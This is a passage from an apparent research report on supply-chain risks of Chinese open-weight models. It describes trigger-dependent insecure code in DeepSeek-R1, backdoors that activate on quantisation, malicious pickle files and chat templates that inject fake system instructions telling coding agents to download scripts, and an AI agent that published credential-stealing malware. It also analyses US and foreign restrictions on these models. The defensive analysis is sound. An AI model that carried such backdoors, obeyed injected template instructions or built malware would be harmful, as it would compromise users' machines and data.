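|---|---|---|---|
| Equally charged topics with no link to China | No increase in flaws | Little increase | Similar increase |
| The same prompts in Western models | No increase | Little increase | Similar increase |
| Other Chinese models | Increase only if their developers did the same | Increase where the political training is similar | Similar increase |
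| R1 with its political training undone | Increase may remain | Increase shrinks | Increase remains |

The last test best distinguishes the second explanation from the third. R1-1776, Perplexity's version of R1 with the censorship trained out, is an obvious model to use, but the experimenter would first have to check that the bias was gone. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that removing a model's refusals left its bias about Taiwan in place.

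Researchers could also change the model's activations directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and adjusted its strength while the models answered political questions. Researchers could turn that feature down and check whether code written for prompts that mention Tibet becomes more secure. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.

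### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody appears to have published a successful independent replication of the R1 result by December 2026. The failed attempt came from two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz (a username) describes four approaches:

- The pair first copied CrowdStrike's method with two of its prominent triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each.
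- They then asked the AI judge simpler yes-or-no questions about particular flaws.
- They tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general.
- Finally, they ran 282 prompts from an existing security benchmark, which finds flaws with a code scanner instead of an AI judge.

They noticed no effect on security or programming ability. R1 began refusing the programming problems only when the customer was described as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

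This is evidence against a large, easily reproduced effect, but it doesn't rule out the rise from 19% to 27% that CrowdStrike reported. With 100 answers per condition, a standard statistical test would miss that rise about seven times in ten. A commenter also noticed that R1's code was vulnerable about 85% of the time even without triggers, which left little room for it to get worse. The tasks or the scoring must have differed a good deal from CrowdStrike's to produce such a high rate. The researchers acknowledge that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

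The closest follow-up on other models is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor. It tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with almost the same system prompt, but its main result concerns a different trigger. When the prompt said the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

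The increase for Qwen is large enough to justify a replication. The DeepSeek result shows almost no change, and Booz Allen gives no margin of error. According to its technical appendix, Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 triggers, that would be fewer than eight programs for each combination. Booz Allen also included the controls that CrowdStrike's result needs, the Islamic State and harmless customers such as a local restaurant, but it didn't publish their vulnerability scores.

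Booz Allen paired requests for work against China with similar requests about Russia. Its chart shows average refusal rates of 80% or less on the China tasks, so its claim that the Chinese models refused every China request and accepted every Russia one can't be literally true. A clear difference in refusal rates between the two sets would still be evidence of political training, though not of sabotaged code.

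Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It told Fox News that it had used the Chinese models online, so the results may not apply to downloaded weights. In the same article, the AI researcher Lennart Heim called deliberate sleeper agents "pretty implausible" and blamed political fine-tuning. He added that a coding agent may read a government agency's name in a file's licence notice, even if the user never mentions it.

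### How others have used the finding

Many later accounts dropped CrowdStrike's qualifications. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* described a higher chance of vulnerable code as a larger number of bugs. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, reported "nearly twice as many flaws" for several groups, although the figures the Post published support this only for the Islamic State.

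*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), went further than CrowdStrike, which had thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had intentionally trained R1 to write insecure code. FDD also wrote that R1 added vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning, and took this as a sign of bias. CrowdStrike had said that about R1's refusals, not the vulnerabilities.

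Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said the finding showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against the United States. Uren thought the technical evidence did not fully justify this claim.

Remler is more careful in an August 2026 Just Security article, writing that the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities rises "by as much as half". But the article leaves out the 19% starting rate, CrowdStrike's view that sabotage was unlikely, and the failed replication, all of which matter to a government deciding whether to restrict the model.

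## Tampered copies and impostor packages compared with developer backdoors

The confirmed attacks on people who download Chinese models have come from outsiders rather than the models' developers. Criminals have published software under DeepSeek's name, put malware in repositories labelled Qwen, and re-uploaded a Qwen model with a trojan attached. Nobody has publicly caught Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot planting a backdoor. An outsider is therefore more likely than the developer to attack someone who downloads models carelessly. A careful laboratory can keep most outsiders away with ordinary precautions, but these don't remove a backdoor in the developer's original file.

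### Who can attack, and how

An outsider can publish an altered copy of a real model, or publish malicious code under a well-known model's name without including a working model.

| | Developer backdoor | Altered re-upload | Impostor package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The developer, or someone who has broken into its systems | Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site | Anyone with an account on a model or software site |
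| Whom it reaches | Everyone who runs that release | People who choose that copy | People who mistake the name |
| What it can do | Change the model's answers and the actions an agent requests | The same, and also carry malware or change the prompt format | Anything the user's account permits, such as stealing passwords |
| How to detect it | Search the weights and watch the model's behaviour, with uncertain results | Compare the copy with the developer's release | Check the account and read the code |
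| What stops it | Nothing reliably; limits on the model's access reduce the harm | Using the original, or repeating the conversion | Official sources, no outside code, an isolated machine |

Altering a model's weights isn't especially difficult, since one person made the backdoored Qwen model BadSeek in a weekend. But a thief who can get a stranger to run a script has little reason to alter weights. A script can steal passwords within seconds, whereas a backdoor in the weights works only after someone enters the right prompt and acts on the answer. An intelligence service might accept that delay in return for an attack that is harder to find. The number of criminal cases is therefore a good guide to what criminals do, but not to what a state might ask a developer to do.

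### How loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's traditional method for saving a model to a file and loading it again. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and these can include importing a function and calling it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one instruction imports the function that runs operating-system commands and a later one calls it with text chosen by the attacker. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone has entered a prompt. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), the hidden command tries to delete every file on the machine.

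Pickle files are still common. Qin and colleagues found them in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Older repositories often contain a pickle file alongside a version in a safer format, and *PickleBall* (2025) counted 1.70 billion monthly downloads for repositories with both.

Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, protect users by allowing only approved pickle instructions by default. Loaders of this kind sometimes reject harmless models, and Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one failed on 51 of 252. Hugging Face also scans pickle files. It had marked 2,998 of 8,859 files "caution" and 21 "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues count all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. Users who see that many false warnings will probably start ignoring them.

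The scanner has also missed real attacks. In January 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious repositories that used a technique it named nullifAI. The attacker put malicious instructions at the beginning of a pickle file and broke the file just after them. Python runs pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones gave the attacker remote control of the machine before Python reached the broken part and reported an error. Hugging Face's scanner first checked whether the file was valid, so it never examined the malicious instructions.

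The attacker had also compressed the files in a format that PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open, which limited the danger. The two repositories didn't imitate a known model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method. Hugging Face removed them within a day and improved its scanner.

An attacker doesn't need pickle if the user agrees to run custom code. A model's configuration file can point to Python files in the same repository, which run if the `trust_remote_code` option is on. Instructions like Moonshot's turn it on, which is a reasonable way to support an unusual model but gets users into the habit of enabling the setting that impostors need.

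Leaving the option off has not always been enough either. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a bug in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading language models, that let a malicious configuration file run code anyway. Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) reports that the bug affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. Nearly two months later, Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reported three flaws that bypassed the same kind of protection in another Hugging Face library.

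The crudest method is a loader script that the attacker instructs the user to run by hand, and no file format can protect a user who runs it.

### What safetensors prevents

A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a description of them, so loading it doesn't run any instructions. According to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), the loader also rejects a file if the arrays don't fill it exactly, which prevents an attacker from adding a program at the end.

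The format protects only the weight file. The same repository can still contain malicious Python or an altered chat template, the small script that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights with minimal effect on its performance. That malware stays inactive until another program extracts and runs it, whereas a trained backdoor consists of ordinary weights and works whenever the model runs.

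### Impostors that borrowed a name

On 29 January 2025, just after DeepSeek became famous, someone uploaded packages named "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software. When a user ran either one, it stole the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. The security firm Positive Technologies reported the packages, and PyPI blocked them less than half an hour after the first one appeared.

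People and programs had downloaded them 222 times by then, including more than 100 times from the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package*. Positive Technologies' breakdown suggests far fewer victims, since only 18 downloads came through pip, the usual installer, and another 18 came from software that copies PyPI's contents to other servers. Neither package contained any weights.

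HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a much larger case, in which the firm found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, in May 2026. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a loader script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux, which many research servers use, the script failed silently because it relied on a Windows tool.

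The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked auto-generated. A high download count is therefore weak evidence that a repository is genuine.

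HiddenLayer then found six related repositories, which another account had uploaded on 24 April. One claimed to be DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two used the name Qwen3.6. All six had nearly the same loader script and fetched their commands from the same web address as the fake OpenAI model. HiddenLayer reported no changes to any model's weights. The attacker used Chinese and American names in the same way, so a ban on Chinese models would have protected people from some of these repositories but not the most popular one.

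Other impostors have supplied no model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository whose only model file was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that gave the attacker remote control. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. A real Qwen model takes up at least hundreds of megabytes, so checking the file size would have exposed the fake.

A campaign that began in September 2026 was more successful. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the firm Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small Qwen2 test models and targeted servers with graphics cards. If a server's owner had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the repository's Python code installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the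 attacker remote access.

The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads but contained no model. Two commercial scanners used by Hugging Face missed the malware in it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and this code was new and written in ordinary Python. Pluto warns that the download count doesn't show how many servers were infected, and it estimates that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000.

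Pluto attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking criminal, partly because of comments in the code, but hasn't identified anyone. In the HiddenLayer case, one of the attacker's servers had also distributed a program that connected to a control server from an earlier malware campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reports that only a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox uses that campaign's malware. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked". Even if Chinese criminals ran both operations, that would not implicate Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose names the attackers exploited.

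Impostor packages are also becoming easier to produce. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole credentials. The agent tested the malware on its own machine and so posted its own keys online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and the security firm JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged a fake Mistral model from the same account.

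### Quantised copies and their makers

Researchers are more likely to run quantised (compressed) copies than any other kind of re-upload. Egashira, Staab and colleagues explain in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that a developer usually publishes the full model, and volunteers or companies then make quantised copies in GGUF, a file format designed for running models on ordinary computers. They counted more than 70,000 models on Hugging Face that used the most popular family of GGUF compression methods.

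Hugging Face data from January 2026 show 8.1 million downloads for Unsloth's copy of DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 million for a copy of a smaller DeepSeek model made by an individual user called bartowski. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth third, behind Qwen and Google, as a source of derivative models. An error or a deliberate change in an Unsloth file could therefore spread to many other models.

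GGUF files, like safetensors, don't run code when they load. But they include the chat template, and the software that runs them ignores any extra data after the weights. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the model's refusals. Such models are popular, and safety researchers also have reasons to want them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 of them in July.

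An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the malicious models, with a Windows trojan hidden after the weights. The more popular one, a version of Qwen3.5, had 1,488 downloads. The chat templates were clean at first, but on 26 November, days after the upload, Mir2k replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted that command into Windows, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

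The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted coding agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), whenever a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. To the user, this would look exactly like a backdoor in the weights, with a trigger and a harmful action, but the attack needed only the template. Scanning the weights for a trigger would have missed it, but anyone who read the template could have found it quickly. Pillar Security had disclosed this kind of attack 16 months earlier.

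*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories on the site at 226,310, so the five models are about one in 45,000. But Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and extra data, so it would have missed a backdoor trained into a model's weights.

None of the attacks in these reports is known to have depended on changing a model's weights. The fake DeepSeek and Qwen repositories used the models' names, the nullifAI files used neither a known name nor a working model, and Mir2k and timdedid tampered with components outside the weights. This pattern may partly reflect what gets checked, since security firms routinely scan for malicious code but hardly anyone tests thousands of re-uploads for trained backdoors.

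### A clean original that turns bad when compressed

Egashira and colleagues showed that a quantised copy can be dangerous even if the person who made it is honest. Quantisation replaces each weight $x$ with a small whole number $q$. In simplified form,

$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x - m}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ and $m$ are a scale and an offset shared by a group of weights. Many slightly different values of $x$ give the same $q$, so an attacker can change the original weights without changing the compressed ones. The attack has three steps:

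1. Train the model to misbehave.
2. Estimate how far each weight can move without changing its compressed value.
3. Train the full-size model to behave well again, keeping each weight within its range.

The published model then behaves normally, and compression restores the bad version. The second step is difficult for GGUF because its software calculates $s$ and $m$ from the weights, so changing one weight can affect others. Egashira and colleagues found that an approximate range was enough. They froze the weights that mattered most for the scales and let the rest, roughly 75–82%, move only towards their rounded values.

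The attack worked on three language models and nine GGUF compression types. In the test of insecure code, the compressed and full-size models differed by up to 88.7 percentage points. A laboratory that tested the full-size model but ran someone's compressed copy could therefore miss the malicious behavior. The attacker could be the original developer or anyone who publishes an altered full-size model for others to compress.

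A quantised copy is also hard to check, because its hash (checksum) can't match the original's. One solution is to repeat the conversion and see whether the result is identical. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper about this problem, cites ggufpacker, a tool that checks whether different machines can reproduce a GGUF copy bit for bit. An exact match would show that the copy's maker added nothing, but it wouldn't detect Egashira and colleagues' attack, in which a conversion done without tampering activates the bad behaviour.

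### Abandoned account names

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name, such as `Author/ModelName`. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the old account name and upload a different model under the same model name. Software that still used the name would then download the new model.

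Transferred models can create a less visible version of the problem. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new owner, so existing code keeps working and users have no reason to update it. If the old owner then deletes its account and a stranger registers the account name, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. They registered abandoned names that the platforms still listed, uploaded models containing their own code, and gained access to the environments where the platforms ran the models. They removed their code afterwards. They also found thousands of public software projects that used names anyone could claim. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared.

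### A careful download, and what remains

Suppose a laboratory wants to run a Qwen model for a series of experiments. A careful download would go like this:

1. **Use the official account.** Follow a link from Alibaba's own site, because search results, trending lists and download counts can all mislead. This would have avoided the fake DeepSeek and Qwen repositories.
2. **Pin the version.** Hugging Face gives every version of a repository an identifier, and the loading library can insist on one. Later changes like Mir2k's then have no effect, and a stranger who takes over an abandoned name can't supply the old version's identifier.
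3. **Match the hash.** Compare it with a value from somewhere other than the download page, such as a laboratory that downloaded the model earlier, since anyone who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature from the developer would be better, but Verma and Patel note that developers rarely sign models.
4. **Choose a safe format.** Download the safetensors files and leave out any pickle files in the same repository.
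5. **Refuse remote code.** Keep `trust_remote_code` off and the loading library up to date. If the model needs custom code, as Kimi K3 does under Moonshot's instructions, read the Python files first and pin them too. A GGUF copy avoids the Python, but usually means trusting whoever made the copy.
6. **Isolate the machine.** Give it no internet connection and no passwords worth stealing. A container, which separates a program from the rest of a computer, may not be enough, because one version of the fake Qwen2 malware could break out of it.

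Suppose Alibaba had trained its official model to upload users' credentials after a certain date, as the SilentCall agents did. The account would be genuine, and the pinned version would be the one Alibaba released. The file would also match its published hash and pass a digital signature check, because Alibaba would have generated both the hash and the signature from the backdoored file.

The safetensors loader would accept the file because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, and refusing remote code would make no difference. The laboratory could scan the weights for a trigger, but a clean result wouldn't rule out a backdoor. Isolation would still help, because an agent without a network connection or real passwords couldn't upload anything sensitive. But it wouldn't protect against a security flaw that the model put into code the laboratory later used on another machine.

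## Government restrictions on Chinese models

As of December 2026, the United States has no general ban on Chinese models. American companies, universities and individuals may legally download Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek and run it on their own machines, unless a contract or funding condition forbids it. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) described the government as relying on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American models. Journalists have since reported wider measures, but these are only proposals.

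Most existing rules concern DeepSeek's app and website, which send users' data to China. The main exception, section 1532 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models even on its own machines.

### Section 1532 and DeepSeek's weights

President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the definition. It covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" from two sources:

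- DeepSeek itself
- High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake

Congress defined "artificial intelligence" by reference to earlier laws, one of which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 answering prompts on an offline server fits that description. The ban has no exception for self-hosting and applies regardless of where the data goes.

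Whether the ban covers derivative models is less clear, because Congress didn't define "developed by" or "successor". Unsloth's compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1 is still DeepSeek's model, so a contractor should assume that the ban covers it. A court could rule either way on R1-1776, because Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's weights and released the result under its own name. Applying the ban to the OpenAI model that CTGT trained with short hints from DeepSeek would be hard to justify.

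### Qwen, Kimi and GLM under the same section

Congress treated other Chinese developers more leniently. It created a second category, the "covered artificial intelligence company", for any company that provides AI models or applications and is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Companies under the influence of those countries, or on certain US government lists, also count. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai qualify because they are based in China. Alibaba is also on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026).

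For these companies, however, the Secretary only has to "consider issuing" guidance against models the Secretary finds to be a national security risk. Section 1532 bars contractors from using Qwen in their Pentagon work only if the Secretary issues guidance against it.

Two specialist summaries blur this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a prohibition on systems from China in general. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), an article by the law firm Freshfields, includes every company based in China in the definition of covered AI. A contractor who relied on either would think Congress had already banned Qwen. The Congressional Research Service's summary, from April 2026, mentions no guidance against any developer other than DeepSeek.

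The definition also became outdated quickly. Congress wrote it when DeepSeek was the Chinese developer that worried Washington most, and Moonshot and Z.ai have since released stronger models. Under section 1532 alone, the Pentagon is barred from running a small DeepSeek model from 2024 but can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. That difference is hard to justify on the basis of backdoor risk.

### What contractors must do

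Section 1532 bars contractors from using covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon. For example, a laboratory might have a Pentagon contract to study the security of AI agents and private money to study how DeepSeek-R1 reasons. It could not use R1 in the Pentagon project, but section 1532 would not restrict the private one. If both projects share a coding assistant built on R1, using that assistant for the Pentagon project could violate the ban.

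This is narrower than the 2018 law against Huawei and ZTE equipment, which generally bars the government from contracting with a company that uses the equipment, even if only for work unrelated to the contract.

Companies may go further than section 1532 requires. Freshfields expects the Pentagon to make contractors certify that they comply, and thinks subcontractors and suppliers should prepare for this too. A false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. A large contractor may find it easier to ban DeepSeek everywhere than to track which employees use it on which project.

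Other sections of the same act address backdoors more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI the Pentagon uses, including protection against data poisoning. Section 1513 calls for security requirements in procurement, which Freshfields notes must address "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems". These sections don't single out models by country, so they could also cover an American model poisoned by a third party.

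### Waivers for research and evaluation

The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, for contractors as well as for the department. The Secretary must decide that a waiver is necessary for one of four purposes:

- "scientifically valid research"
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis that national security requires
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities
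- mission-critical functions

Congress took the definition of scientifically valid research from a 2002 law on education research. The definition includes basic and applied research with a sound rationale, design and interpretation. Most serious work on backdoors would meet that standard. The Secretary must also take any steps they think necessary to reduce the risks of a waiver, which could mean keeping the model on an isolated machine.

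The text sets no deadline for a waiver decision and gives no right of appeal. A group with a six-month contract would probably do better to choose another model for a general experiment on language models. But some research needs DeepSeek. For example, a Pentagon contractor that wanted to repeat CrowdStrike's test of R1 would need a waiver, even though the Pentagon has an obvious interest in the result.

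### Section 6604 and the intelligence agencies

Congress used a narrower definition for the intelligence agencies. Section 6604 required the Director of National Intelligence to write, within 60 days, standards for removing a "covered application" from national security systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* defines the term as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". The standards also apply when a contractor runs such a system for an agency. National security systems include those that handle classified information or intelligence work, but not those for routine administration such as payroll.

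Section 6604 by itself probably doesn't cover self-hosted weights, because a downloaded file of weights is not an application or a service in the ordinary sense. U.S. Congress (2025) also placed it right after a section about "publicly available models hosted in classified environments", so the drafters knew how to describe a self-hosted model and chose not to in section 6604. The Director could still write broader rules under other powers, and a cautious agency might remove the weights anyway.

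Researchers also get more leeway under the Director's standards than at the Pentagon. The standards must include exceptions for research and national security purposes, along with rules for reducing the risk, while Pentagon researchers need the Secretary to approve each case.

### Bans on apps and government devices

Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The governors' main concern was that the Chinese government could obtain users' data. The US Navy had already told its staff not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", citing concerns about the model's origin and use. That wording could include downloaded weights, whereas most device bans apply to the app.

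Italy was the first foreign government to act against DeepSeek, and it did so on privacy grounds. Its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority called the answers completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

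Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek because the service sent data across the border and could leak information. Australia removed DeepSeek from federal government systems in February, calling it an unacceptable security risk.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had not fully followed Korean law, and the company suspended new downloads of its app there in February. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies abroad without consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April.

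| Measure | Who must comply | What it covers | Does it reach self-hosted weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their Pentagon work | Any AI from DeepSeek or High Flyer | Yes |
| Section 6604 | Operators of the intelligence agencies' national security systems | The DeepSeek application and its successors | Probably not |
| Italy's order | DeepSeek | Processing of Italian users' data | No |
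| Taiwan's ban | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | DeepSeek's AI service | Unclear |
| Australia's direction | Federal government bodies | DeepSeek products, applications and web services | Possibly, as "products" |
| South Korea's suspension, now over | DeepSeek | New downloads of the app | No |

### European, British and Canadian rules on weights

The European Union regulates weights directly, but its rules apply to developers from every country. The AI Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that breaks the rules.

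In principle, the Commission could use that power against a Chinese model. But most of these duties fall on the developer, so a European laboratory that runs an unmodified copy of Kimi takes on few of them.

Canada restricted DeepSeek's chatbot on government mobile devices in February 2025 over privacy concerns. Neither Canada nor Britain appears to have a rule against running Chinese model weights.

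### Proposals after Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the debate in Washington. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says officials were considering procurement limits, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. That month, Senator Cotton asked for a ban on federal contractors using the models. In November, the joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee recommended limits on federal and other sensitive uses.

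The administration has also considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, which was meant to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. The plan was meant for companies such as Airbnb, so it might never affect a university laboratory.

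A court could strike down even a disclosure rule. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies say whether their products contained minerals that might have financed war in Central Africa. The court found that this forced companies to criticise their own products. A rule that required only a plain statement such as "we use Qwen" would be easier to defend, but if the government said it planned to name and shame companies, that would help anyone who challenged the rule.

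### The September advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

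Like the Select Committee's similar complaint about DeepSeek, the accusation concerns how the companies built their models, so it is not evidence of backdoors.

The accusation could still affect access, because it gives the government another reason to impose sanctions. CTB and Zhou Zhou report fears that the Commerce Department would put the developers on its Entity List over distillation, though it had not done so by mid-October. A listing probably would not block American access to published weights, since the list mainly restricts what people can send to a company, but *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* suggests that it would block access to the company's technology. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 in 2026 even though its developer, Z.ai, had been on the list under its old name, Zhipu, since January 2025.

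### Bills in Congress

Several bills would go further than section 1532. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from China and other adversaries, with exceptions for research and testing. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which would probably make it illegal even for a private individual to download Qwen. The bill that The Star reported in September would instead publicise the risks of Chinese models and promote American ones. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

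The next annual defence act is more likely to become law. By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The main AI provisions in the committee's summary of its bill include security standards for AI agents, but no new ban on Chinese models. The standards would help against backdoors in models from any country.

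Representative Richard McCormick proposed in the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon brief members on how it uses open-weight models and whether it plans to adopt more. The proposal suggests that some members don't know how much the Pentagon relies on these models.

The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) combines the defence bill with the annual intelligence bill, so Congress could use it to amend both section 1532 and section 6604. Contractors should check the enacted version, because a small change to the definition of covered AI could add Qwen or Kimi.

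### Legal obstacles to a general ban

The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys and runs. DeepSeek could object that Congress singled it out by name, since the Constitution forbids laws that punish a named party without a trial. Kaspersky and Huawei both made this argument against earlier federal bans and lost. The courts treated those bans as security precautions, and they would probably treat section 1532 the same way.

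A ban on private downloads would face stronger free speech objections under the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which began with a copy of the *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Opponents of a ban can argue that people have a similar right to receive published weights.

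Weights are an imperfect match for source code, because people can't read them the way they read a program. The government could argue that weights are closer to a machine than to a book. Researchers could rebut this argument better than most users, because they study the weights themselves and publish what they learn.

In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, so the First Amendment doesn't rule out every restriction on Chinese technology. But the Court relied on the government's interest in keeping the data of 170 million American users from China, and a self-hosted model sends no such data. To defend a ban on weights, the government would have to rely on the risk of sabotage, for which it has little public evidence, or on the models' political bias. An argument about bias would invite stricter review, because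 the ban would then target the content of the models' output.

The president also has less power than Congress to restrict model weights. The Commerce Department's power to block foreign technology comes from an emergency-powers law that bars the president from restricting imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020, two federal courts blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. Nobody has tested in court whether model weights count as informational materials. If they do, a general ban would need a new act of Congress.

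### Limits from Beijing

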